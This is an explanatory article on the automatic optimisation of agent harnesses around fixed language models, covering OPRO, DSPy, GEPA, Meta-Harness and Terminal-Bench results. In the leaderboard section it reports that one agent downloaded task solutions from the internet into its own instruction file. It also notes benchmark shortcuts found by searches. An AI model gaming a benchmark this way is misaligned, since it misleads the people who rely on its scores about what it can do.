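# Automatic optimisation of agent harnesses: how the code, tools and prompts around a language model are tuned, and how the gains are tested

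## What an agent harness is, and what it means to optimise one

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets the model act: its prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks. Older texts often call it a "scaffold". Optimising a harness means searching for one that helps a given model succeed at more of its tasks, without changing the model. Engineers have long done this by hand. Since early 2026, a growing number of methods have used a coding agent to rewrite the harness, run it on tasks and keep the versions that score best. In *Meta-Harness*, a paper on searching over whole harness programs, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) think their approach became practical only around then, after coding agents had improved greatly.

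### One task from start to finish

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file or run a program. It also keeps nothing between calls, so any information it needs about earlier steps has to be in the text of the current call. That text has a maximum length, the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of jobs to do at a computer's command line. One task, which Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reproduces, is to train a fastText model, a small text classifier, on a folder of Yelp reviews. The model file must be smaller than 150 MB, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private test set, and be saved at /app/model.bin.

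The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, the task, and a description of the tools. A tool is an operation that the harness carries out at the model's request, here mostly running a shell command. Suppose the model's first output is a request to list the data folder. The harness extracts the request from the output, runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. With the file names in its context, the model outputs a script to convert the reviews, and the harness runs that too. A few rounds later, the harness has run code that trains a classifier, but the 400 MB result is far over the size limit, so the model's next request is to train a smaller one. Eventually the model outputs a message that the work is finished, and the harness stops.

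This cycle is called the agent loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it as the core logic that coordinates the user, the model and the tools in Codex CLI, the company's command-line coding agent.

Grading starts after the agent has finished, and the harness has no part in it. Test programs inspect the files the agent has left. An attempt must pass every test to get any credit, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.61 gets none. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran the task with a range of models and harnesses, and only 3.3% of the attempts passed.

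A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Its execution trace is the record of every prompt, model output, tool call and result. Two rollouts of the same task in the same harness usually differ because the model's outputs are partly random.

### What each part of a harness decides

| Part | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the model reads before it starts and at each step | An instruction to check the file size before finishing |
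| Tools | Which operations the model can request, and in what format | Shell commands and file access, which the model requests in JSON, a structured text format |
| Memory | Which parts of the past come back into the context, and in what form | A summary that replaces the oldest steps when space runs short |
| Control flow | How many model calls there are, in what order, and when the run ends | A second model call that reviews the work of the first |
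| Checks | What happens to an output before the harness acts on it or accepts it | A warning and a retry when the model outputs invalid JSON |

Definitions of a harness vary in breadth. Lee and colleagues define it narrowly, as a program that determines what context the model sees at each step. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) include everything other than the weights that governs how the model handles a task, including skills, which are files of reusable instructions. The broader definition is more useful because optimisers change all of these things.

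Newcomers tend to underrate the importance of memory in a harness. Every round of the loop adds text, and a long job can fill the context window. Terminus 2, the plain harness that the Terminal-Bench team supplies as a baseline, summarises the history once fewer than 8,000 tokens of free space remain. Buchanan and colleagues had to raise that threshold to about 131,000 for two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, because some runs ended early when the summary came too late to leave room for another turn. A bigger window does not settle the matter, because models typically attend to only part of a long context, according to *Fragments* (2026), a set of notes from a software retreat. One participant keeps the agent's instruction file under 200 lines for that reason.

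### The objective

Let M be the target model, the fixed model that attempts the tasks (papers also say "executor" or "solver"). Let H be a harness, x a task from some distribution of tasks 𝒳, τ a rollout, and r the reward that the rollout earns. Write 𝔼 for the average over tasks drawn from 𝒳 and over the rollouts that M may produce on them inside H. The best harness, as Lee and colleagues define it, is then

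$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\, J_M(H), \qquad \text{where } J_M(H) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,]$$

The optimal harness is the one among all possible harnesses with the highest average reward, taken over tasks of the relevant kind and over the randomness of individual rollouts. For the fastText task, the reward r is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. M appears only as a subscript and is held fixed.

Nobody can compute that average over all possible tasks, so an optimiser works with an estimate. Ding and colleagues score a harness on a finite set of n tasks by the plain average of its rewards:

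$$S(H) = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{n}$$

Here r₁ is the reward for the rollout on the first task, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The optimiser increases the second quantity, which is meant to increase the first quantity too. Most of the argument about reported gains is over whether the first quantity actually rises.

When cost matters as well as success, Lee and colleagues keep a Pareto frontier, the set of harnesses that no other harness beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

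Papers call this kind of optimisation "end-to-end" because only the final success of the whole harness counts. An engineer could instead grade each part separately, for instance by the share of relevant passages that a memory component retrieves. Such local measures can mislead, because a component that retrieves more may also crowd the context and lead the model to get a command wrong many steps later. The tests in Terminal-Bench suit the end-to-end approach because, as Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains, they verify the final state of the machine. However, a single pass or fail after an hour of work does not show which part of the harness caused a failure.

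In the automated version, a second model, the proposer, reads past results and writes the next harness. The search starts from an initial harness, and researchers measure the gain against it. A human engineer who reads failed runs and adjusts the prompts has the same objective but tries far fewer candidates. Unlike training, which changes M's weights and so requires access to them, harness optimisation requires only the ability to call the model. It produces code and text that a person can read.

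It is harder to distinguish a better harness from one that just uses more computation. Test-time scaling means raising the score by using more computation on each task, for example by making ten attempts and taking a vote. Anyone can do that with the initial harness, without searching for a better one. If an optimised harness makes ten times as many model calls as the initial one, some of its gain may come from the extra calls alone.

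### How much the harness matters

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 command-line tasks, from system administration to training models. Each task has its own isolated environment, a human-written reference solution and a set of tests. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 tasks whose outside dependencies had changed, whose time or memory limits were too tight, or whose instructions did not match the tests.

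SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real issues from open-source projects on GitHub. For each issue, the agent must change the project's code so that the issue's tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that OpenAI published after professional developers audited the original.

The usual evidence that harnesses matter comes from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in early 2026. Lee and colleagues collected its results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 62.9% in Terminus 2. It solved 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, a harness from KRAFTON AI and Ludo Robotics, and 81.8% in ForgeCode. The best and worst of these four hand-built harnesses differ by almost 24 points.

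Both ends of that range are uncertain. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the ForgeCode figure from its public code. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* later reported that in several runs ForgeCode's agent had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it into its own instruction file; the maintainers rescored those runs to zero. On 27 April 2026 Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* listed the pair at 79.8%, so the correction, if that is what changed the score, had a small effect. At the low end, defects in the benchmark seem to have reduced Claude Code's score. When the maintainers compared versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the benchmark, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, more than any other pair they showed. The Chinese company Z.ai had earlier found, while repairing the benchmark, that some environments lacked a program that Claude Code crashed without.

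That leaves a gap of roughly 12 points between Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, which is still large. But Terminus-KIRA's makers had refined it on Terminal-Bench itself, so even this gap may overstate the difference a user would notice on other work.

Speed also accounts for part of such gaps. With GPT 5.4, Buchanan and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex scored about 20 points above Terminus 2 under the standard time limits. When they extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly been getting the same model to the same solutions sooner, which is useful but different from solving more problems.

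Newer models have since superseded all of these. On a July 2026 copy of the official 2.1 leaderboard, Terminal-Bench listed GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Those gaps are much narrower than the ones for Opus 4.6. Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark and found the opposite order, with 76.4% in Terminus 2 and 57.3% in Codex. Its Codex runs lasted less than half as long on average, which suggests different settings, so a harness gap is hard to interpret without knowing who measured it and how.

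By October 2026 the best scores on version 2.1 had passed 87%, and the maintainers had moved on to version 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks and a limit of eight hours for each. Terminal-Bench chose that limit so that strong models would rarely run out of time. In late November Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the harness used with each model, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code is at the top with 64.8%. It lists only one harness per model, though, so it can't be used to repeat the Opus 4.6 comparison with newer models.

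### Task sets and success rates

An optimiser tries many harnesses and keeps the one that scores best, but that harness may only have been lucky. If the target model solves each of four tasks half the time, a harness gets all four right in one run out of sixteen. If a proposer writes twenty such harnesses, all equally good, the chance that at least one of them scores 100% is about 72%, and an optimiser that looks only at this score will pick it.

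Researchers therefore divide their tasks into three sets. The proposer may read scores and traces from the search set, the validation set is used only to choose among candidates, and the final harness runs on the held-out set only after the search is over. This split protects less than it appears to, because held-out tasks from the same benchmark share its protocol, meaning the way it presents and scores tasks, including file layout, formatting, tool names and order of outputs. A harness can contain a shortcut, a rule that exploits how the benchmark is built, which raises its score on both the search set and the held-out set.

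Studies in this field often use two success rates. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, leaderboard scores are generally averages over several runs of the whole task set, so they are pass@1 scores. The table gives invented results for three harnesses, with four rollouts on each of four tasks.

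| Successes in four rollouts | Initial harness | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| pass@1 | 43.75% | 68.75% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Harness A makes the model far more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time, while harness B lets it solve one task it couldn't solve before and changes nothing else. For values of k between one and the number of rollouts, the standard method computes pass@k by averaging over every set of k rollouts. With the initial harness, five of the six possible pairs of rollouts on task 2 contain a success, and three of the six on task 3, so pass@2 is (1 + 5/6 + 1/2 + 0) / 4, or 58.3%. A high pass@k helps a user only if something can recognise which attempts worked.

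### Two cases at the edge

Suppose a harness puts each question to the model five times and returns the most common answer. The new code leaves the model's weights unchanged and probably raises the score, so by the formula this is a better harness. But it also costs about five times as much to run, and the same vote might have raised the initial harness's score as much.

A harness can also solve tasks without ever calling the model. Ding and colleagues found one in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. Its 503 lines of fixed rules solved every task in the search set. The formula still includes M, but any other model would have given the same score.

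## Earlier methods that tuned one part of the system

Before 2026, most automatic optimisers changed one part of a harness and left the rest to an engineer. Some edited a single instruction. Others edited the prompts of a program with several model calls, the notes an agent carries from task to task, or the code that arranges the model calls. The methods also differed in what the proposer could read about earlier attempts, from only a score to a written account of what went wrong.

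### Prompts

The simplest loop is OPRO (optimisation by prompting), which Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* in September 2023. At each step, the proposer receives three sample problems and the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores. Eight calls to the proposer give up to eight new instructions. The target model answers a set of problems using each new instruction, and the resulting scores go into the next step. The proposer never receives the target model's outputs.

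On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with the standard hand-written instruction "Let's think step by step." OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. The search used only 3.5% of the training problems, about 260. The gain was much smaller with text-bison, another Google model, which scored 65.6% with the best hand-written instruction and 68.5% with OPRO's.

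It is hard for a proposer to draw general lessons from scores alone. For example, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% with PaLM 2-L, but an instruction that combined it with "step by step" scored 49.4%, lower than either part on its own.

*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reran the loop with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and argued that small models are limited as optimisers. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (October 2026) still took OPRO as the representative method, and distinguished two reasons why such optimisers fail. The model may miss the structure of the problem, or it may make errors in carrying out the steps.

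OPRO tunes one instruction for one model call. Many systems chain several calls, and usually only the final answer has a score. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, dealt with this by treating the chain as a program. The engineer writes it out of modules and declares only what goes into each module and what comes out, for instance "context, question -> answer". An optimiser then fills in the prompts:

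1. It runs the program on training questions and discards the runs that end in a wrong answer.
2. From the successful runs, it keeps each module's inputs and outputs as worked examples.
3. It tries different sets of these examples in the prompts and keeps the set that scores best on validation questions.

Nobody has to label the intermediate steps. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 in a two-search program scored 31.2% with ordinary examples from the training set and 39.6% with examples from the program's own successful runs.

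In a DSPy test on GSM8K, two rounds of this procedure raised GPT-3.5's score from 25.2% to 61.7% with the simplest program, where the model has to give its answer directly. Khattab and colleagues read the resulting prompts and found that the examples let the model write out its reasoning inside the answer field. The scorer allowed this because it checked only the final number. The reasoning does help with the maths, so this is hardly cheating, but it shows that a search can raise a score by using a loose formatting rule.

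The first DSPy optimisers chose examples but did not change the instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, June 2024) introduced MIPRO, which tunes both. MIPRO collects worked examples as the earlier optimisers did. A proposer then uses a summary of the data and the program to draft several instructions for each module. A statistical model predicts which combinations of instructions and examples will score well, and MIPRO tests these on small batches of questions and uses the results to update the predictions.

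A single final score does not show which part of the system is at fault, a problem called credit assignment. MIPRO addresses it by varying all the prompts and estimating from many trials how much each choice contributes.

With Llama 3 8B as the target model, MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven programs, by up to 13 points. Most of the gain came from tuning the examples. Tuning the instructions helped more than tuning the examples on a version of HotPotQA with special formatting rules for people, dates and places. The untuned program scored 6% on this task, compared with 10.4% with tuned examples alone, 14.6% with tuned instructions alone, and 23.3% with both. A second version, MIPROv2, is part of DSPy and of Meta's llama-prompt-ops, and later papers use it as a baseline.

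*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), also from June 2024, passes written criticism backwards through the system. The name refers to the gradients that train a neural network, which are numbers that show how each weight should change to reduce the error. The word is a metaphor here, and the method uses no calculus. In a system with one prompt, the target model answers a question and a second call evaluates the answer. A third call turns the evaluation into criticism of the answer. A fourth receives the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and writes advice on the prompt. A fifth rewrites the prompt to follow the advice.

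In one example, a prompt's score on a reasoning task rose from 77.8% to 91.9% after TextGrad added an instruction to list each item with its quantity before summing. In a better-known result, GPT-4o's score on a set of very hard science questions rose from 51% to 55%. But there TextGrad revised the individual answers at test time, so the gain came from extra computation on each question and did not produce a better prompt. *TextualVerifier* (2025) later added a majority-vote check on the reasoning, which raised a TextGrad score from 68.2% to 70.4% using an average of 5.9 model calls.

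*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, July 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the proposer execution traces as well as scores, plus any text the scorer can produce, such as a compiler's error message. It also keeps several candidates, whereas TextGrad in effect works only on the latest version.

### One GEPA step by hand

Suppose a program answers questions from two Wikipedia articles. It first searches with the question and summarises the results. In stage one, a model call writes a second search query from the question and the summary. In stage two, another call writes the answer. Each stage has its own prompt, so a candidate is a pair of prompts. The numbers in this example are invented.

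Suppose the search has produced three candidates so far, and GEPA has run each on four validation questions:

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

GEPA first chooses a parent. It drops A because B does at least as well on every question and better on two. It keeps C, which has the same average as A, because no other candidate solves question 3. B has the top score on three questions and C on one, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. A method that always chose the candidate with the best average would never pick C.

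Suppose GEPA picks candidate C and the stage-one prompt is next to be revised. That prompt is close to the one Agrawal and colleagues started from: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA runs C on three training questions. One asks for the 2011 population of the archipelago that contains the parish of Curral das Freiras. The first search finds the article on the parish, and the summary gives the parish's own population. The model then writes the query "Curral das Freiras population 2011", which finds the same article again, and the final answer is wrong. The scorer returns 0 and feedback that the article on Madeira is still missing. The second question fails in much the same way, because the program finds an article on a song but needs the one on the album. The third succeeds, so C scores 1/3.

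The proposer receives the stage-one prompt, the three traces, the scores and the feedback. It writes a new prompt with instructions to search for the larger place or work mentioned in the summary and avoid repeating the question. With this prompt, the program gets two of the same three questions right, up from one. Because the score improved, the new candidate, D, joins the pool and runs on all four validation questions. If it had scored 1/3 again, GEPA would have discarded it after six rollouts.

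Suppose D solves questions 1 and 3. D does at least as well as C on every question and better on question 1, so C drops out too. The next parent will be B with probability 3/5 or D with probability 2/5. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would return B, which still has the highest average.

One extra success in three questions could easily be luck. GEPA uses the small batch only to avoid running poor candidates on the whole validation set. In the real HotpotQA experiment that set had 300 questions, so an accepted step used 306 rollouts, and only the first three gave the proposer any information.

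For this kind of program, GEPA's final prompt for GPT-4.1 mini is about a page long, and its main advice is much the same as D's. The model's score on HotpotQA rose from 38% to 69%. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 65.2% with GEPA, compared with 58.7% with MIPROv2 and 59.1% with TextGrad.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9% and GRPO 48.9%, although GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO scored higher on AIME, a maths competition, with 38% to GEPA's 32%. Keeping several candidates seems to account for much of GEPA's advantage. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average, but only 6.1 when it always chose the best candidate as parent. Later work, including Meta-Harness, has used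 GEPA as a baseline.

### Accumulated notes

A prompt optimiser normally stops before the system goes into use, but Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps adding to a set of notes as the agent works. One model call attempts a task, another reviews what helped and what went wrong, and a third curates the notes, which go into the context for later tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (October 2025) reported an average gain of 10.6% over strong baselines on agent tasks.

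In a test by Lee and colleagues on three difficult text-classification datasets, ACE did little better than a prompt containing all the labelled examples. ACE averaged 40.9%, while the prompt scored 40.8% and added about a quarter as much context. ACE may suit agents better than classification, where the raw examples already contain most of what its notes could record.

In January 2026, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* introduced a method that searches over ways of building the context, whereas ACE's way of reflecting and curating is fixed. The new method needed 4.8 times fewer rollouts than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy, but in Lee and colleagues' classification test it averaged 40.0%, slightly below ACE.

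### Workflows and agent code

Another line of work let the proposer write code. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, from August 2024, Hu, Lu and Clune had a "meta agent" program new agents in Python. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, then writes a new agent, which is tested on validation tasks and added to the archive with its score. The best agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and by 14.4 points on a maths benchmark.

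AFlow followed in October 2024. It also represents a workflow as code, but organises the search as a tree in which each new workflow is a modified version of its parent. AFlow picks a promising workflow, has a model change it, runs the result, and records whether the change helped for later steps to use. Its workflows scored 5.7% higher on average than hand-designed ones across six benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a database of programs, puts some of the better ones into a prompt, has Gemini models propose changes, and scores the results automatically. Agrawal and colleagues point out that it targets a single hard problem, whereas a prompt optimiser looks for something that works across many tasks. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs.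 OpenEvolve, an open-source version, made the same kind of search available for other programs, including harnesses.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, comes closest to whole-harness optimisation. Its archive starts with a single coding agent. Each round selects a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. A model diagnoses the parent's failures from its logs and suggests an improvement, which the parent implements by editing its own code. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, so that later rounds can build on it. Over one search, the success rate on SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

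The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its harness while keeping the language model fixed, and the agent in that harness is also part of the proposer. For this reason, *SIA*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, groups it with Meta-Harness and a newer system called Hyperagents.

### Whether short feedback is enough for a whole harness

In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues argue that most of these methods suit whole harnesses poorly because a harness acts over a long run. A choice about what to store or show can cause a failure many steps later, and a short summary of the failure tends to leave out the cause. Two of the group also worked on earlier methods themselves, Khattab on DSPy, MIPRO and GEPA, and Qizheng Zhang on ACE.

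Suppose, for example, that a harness running the fastText task from Terminal-Bench keeps only the last ten lines of each command's output. Early in the run, the model prints fastText's list of commands, and the harness cuts off the line about compressing a finished classifier. Forty steps later, the classifier is still over 150 MB and the attempt fails. A summary would probably read "model file too large", and a proposer that saw only the summary might add a reminder to check the size, even though the model had been checking it all along. Only the trace shows that the line was missing, and the fix is to keep more of each command's output.

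Lee and colleagues estimated how much text one evaluation generates in the largest setting of each paper, to show how little information earlier proposers had. Among the earlier methods, TTT-Discover, a 2026 method for hard discovery problems, had the highest estimate.

| Method | What the proposer receives | Tokens per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Past instructions and scores | 2,000 |
| GEPA | Reflections on traces | 8,000 |
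| TextGrad | Criticism of the current version | 15,000 |
| AlphaEvolve | Past programs and scores | 22,000 |
| TTT-Discover | A fragment of the previous solution | 26,000 |
| Meta-Harness | Code, scores and traces of all earlier harnesses | up to 10,000,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of almost 400. These figures are rough, and the paper's text gives the earlier range as 100 to 30,000 tokens. They also reflect the tasks as much as the methods, since an hour of command-line work produces far more text to read than a grade-school maths problem, whichever optimiser is used. An evaluation can produce 10 million tokens, which is more than any proposer could read at once, so the proposer in Meta-Harness searches the files and opens a selection.

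Lee and colleagues accept that compressed feedback was a practical choice, and it is often a good one for a single prompt. In the two-stage program above, three complete traces fit easily into one model call, so GEPA loses very little by keeping its feedback short. All of GEPA's runs with GPT-4.1 mini, on six benchmarks, cost only $86. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA needed between 6 and 179 training rollouts to match GRPO's best validation score, excluding validation runs. Even with only scores and a few sample problems, OPRO found an instruction at the sixth step that scored 78.2% on its training sample.

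Giving the proposer more history did not always help. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried a version of OPRO in which the proposer received full records of every stage, and saw no apparent gain over the simpler version. But their programs made only a few model calls, and the proposer in most of their experiments was GPT-3.5, which may have been too weak to use a long record. With Claude Opus 4.6 as proposer, Lee and colleagues found that more history helped even on text classification, which had the least to read of their three tasks. The median harness scored 50.0% when the proposer could open the raw traces, and 34.9% when it had only code, scores and summaries.

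## Meta-Harness: searching over whole harness programs

Meta-Harness lets the proposer rewrite any part of a harness and read the full record of earlier attempts. Lee and colleagues published the method in March 2026 and tested it on text classification, olympiad mathematics and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Other researchers soon adopted it as a standard example of whole-harness optimisation. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), which studies where the gains from such methods come from, uses Meta-Harness in its main experiments.

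### How the search works

In these experiments each harness is one Python file. Qizheng Zhang, a co-author, describes the simplest harness as a file whose only line calls the language model, in the Heavybit podcast interview *Ep. #3, Exploring Recursive Intelligence with Qizheng Zhang*. An extra line before the call can put past examples into the prompt, and a loop around the call turns the program into an agent. The searches found harnesses of roughly 100 to 1,000 lines.

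After evaluation, each harness gets its own folder containing its source code, scores and the execution traces of its rollouts. The proposer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which finds text across files, and cat, which prints a file. If several harnesses failed the same task, for example, the proposer can search all their traces for one error message and open only the files that contain it.

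In outline, the algorithm is:

```
evaluate each initial harness on the search set
save its code, scores and traces in a folder

repeat N times:
    the proposer searches the folders
    the proposer writes k new harnesses
    for each new harness:
        if it passes a quick check:
            evaluate it on the search set
            save its code, scores and traces in a new folder

return the Pareto frontier of all saved harnesses
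```

The quick check is a small script that loads the new file and runs it on a few examples, so a broken program wastes seconds instead of hours. A separate program, not the proposer, runs the evaluation. If there is a held-out set, every harness on the final frontier runs on it.

Unlike GEPA, Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing a parent. The proposer can edit any earlier harness, combine several, or write one from scratch. In practice it often starts from a strong earlier harness. Lee and colleagues kept the loop simple so that the method would improve as coding agents do.

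The drawback is that the search then depends heavily on the proposer and its instruction file. Lee and colleagues found that editing this file affected the search more than changing the number of iterations or candidates, and they recommend a few short runs just to get the instructions right. In a revised workshop version, they acknowledge that they did not measure how sensitive the results are to the file's wording, and that a different proposer might do better or worse. *HERO* (2026), a paper on program generation, later ran an adapted copy of the loop with GPT-5 as the proposer, so at least the loop does not require Claude.

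Open Skill Index's *Meta-harness meta-harness-terminal-bench-2* reproduces the instruction file from the released code for Terminal-Bench. The proposer may change almost anything in the program, but the file is strict about how it works:

- Each iteration must produce one new harness that tests one hypothesis, with a prediction of how much the pass rate will rise.
- The proposer must study successful traces as well as failed ones.
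- It may not mention task names or write hints for particular tasks. Any advice in the harness should be useful to a human developer on many unfamiliar tasks.
- It may not stop early on the grounds that the best harness is already optimal.

### The size and cost of a run

The original paper describes a typical run as about 60 harnesses in 20 iterations. In the revised version, Lee and colleagues replaced that figure with a count for each experiment:

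| Experiment | Iterations | Harnesses evaluated | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 20 | 40 | 4 hours | $100–200 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40 | 109 | 8 hours | $800 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 | 10 | 40–48 hours | $700 |

These costs leave out developing the code, rerunning the baselines and the final runs for the leaderboard.

In the Terminal-Bench run, the proposer read a median of 82 files per iteration, and never fewer than 69. About 41% were source code, 40% were execution traces, and only 6% were score files or summaries.

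The total effort was probably larger than the ten harnesses in that run suggest. Lee and colleagues report that the proposer consulted more than 20 earlier harnesses per step, so the folders must have included material from other runs. In the tenth iteration, the proposer cited a result from a separate, earlier search. When the Heavybit interviewer asked how many runs the Terminal-Bench result had taken, Zhang estimated 50 to 100 end-to-end experiments, which gives more chances for a harness to score well by luck.

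### Text classification

The first experiment is the cheapest to run and the best controlled. The target model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, receives labelled examples one at a time, and the harness decides what to store from them. The model then labels a held-out test set using whatever the harness puts in the prompt.

The task uses three datasets. In the first, the model predicts which starting chemicals would produce a given molecule, choosing from 180 classes. In the second, it matches symptoms to one of 22 diseases, and in the third, it matches a description of a legal case to one of 215 criminal charges. The search started from existing methods for the task, including ACE and prompts with various numbers of labelled examples.

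| Harness | Chemistry | Symptoms | Law | Average | Added context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.0% | 63.2% | 7.0% | 27.4% | 0 |
| All examples in the prompt | 15.0% | 78.3% | 29.0% | 40.8% | 12,300 |
| ACE | 16.0% | 77.8% | 29.0% | 40.9% | 50,800 |
| Meta-Harness | 14.0% | 86.8% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 11,400 |

The new harness's average score is 7.7 points higher than ACE's, and it adds less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain comes from the law dataset, where it leads by 16 points. On chemistry it scores slightly below ACE.

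The harness in the table is the most accurate of the eight on the final frontier. Two of the others scored 48.2% and 47.5%, so the result does not depend on one lucky program. The one that adds the least context, roughly 3% as much as ACE, scored 40.1%, which is close to ACE's score.

Lee and colleagues then ran the top harness on nine classification datasets not used in the search, on subjects such as product reviews, news topics and customers' questions to a bank. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% for a prompt with no examples. It beat ACE on six of the nine, but ACE was ahead by 7 points on a dataset of numbers in financial filings. This is good evidence that the search found something useful for classification in general, although the lead over ACE shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9.

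### Does the search need the traces?

Meta-Harness was also compared with other optimisers on the same classification task. Each method used the same proposer model and could evaluate the same number of harnesses. The simplest was best-of-N, in which the proposer writes every candidate from the same starting point without seeing earlier results. From TTT-Discover, the comparison used only the rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on.

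Lee and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness with less information. In one condition the proposer could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses but not their traces. In another it also received summaries written by a language model. The table combines the two experiments. All the scores are from the search set, so they are not comparable with the test scores above.

| Method | Median harness | Best harness |
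|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 32.6% | 40.2% |
| Best-of-N | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1% | 45.6% |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1% | 43.3% |
| Meta-Harness, code and scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Meta-Harness, code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Meta-Harness with traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Without traces, Meta-Harness did about as well as best-of-N, so a strong coding agent gained almost nothing from having the code and score of every earlier harness. With traces, the median harness beat the best one from any other method. Meta-Harness matched the final scores of OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover after four evaluations, a tenth of the budget.

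This is the strongest evidence in the paper for its main idea, but it covers one task and apparently one search per condition, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary if the search were repeated. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to both the traces and the full history, but no condition gave the proposer traces from only the latest few harnesses, so the older history may matter much less than the traces.

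GEPA's poor result is less informative, because GEPA is a prompt optimiser and was used here to rewrite a program that manages memory across many examples.

### Olympiad mathematics

In the second experiment, the harness helps a model solve olympiad problems by searching a collection of about 535,000 solved problems for similar ones and adding them, with their solutions, to the prompt. Such searches usually use BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The harness that Meta-Harness found still uses BM25, but it searches differently depending on the branch of mathematics.

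The search set had 250 problems, according to the main text (an appendix gives 88). Lee and colleagues chose the final harness by its search-set score with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the first experiment. They then tested it with five models on 200 new International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, with three attempts at each. "Dense retrieval" in the table uses a separate model to find texts with a similar meaning.

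| Harness | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 23.0% | 28.8% | 28.6% | 42.6% | 47.6% | 34.1% |
| Plain BM25 | 30.2% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 46.6% | 48.9% | 37.5% |
| Dense retrieval, five examples | 31.1% | 28.3% | 37.1% | 47.2% | 46.7% | 38.1% |
| Meta-Harness | 31.7% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 46.3% | 50.6% | 38.8% |

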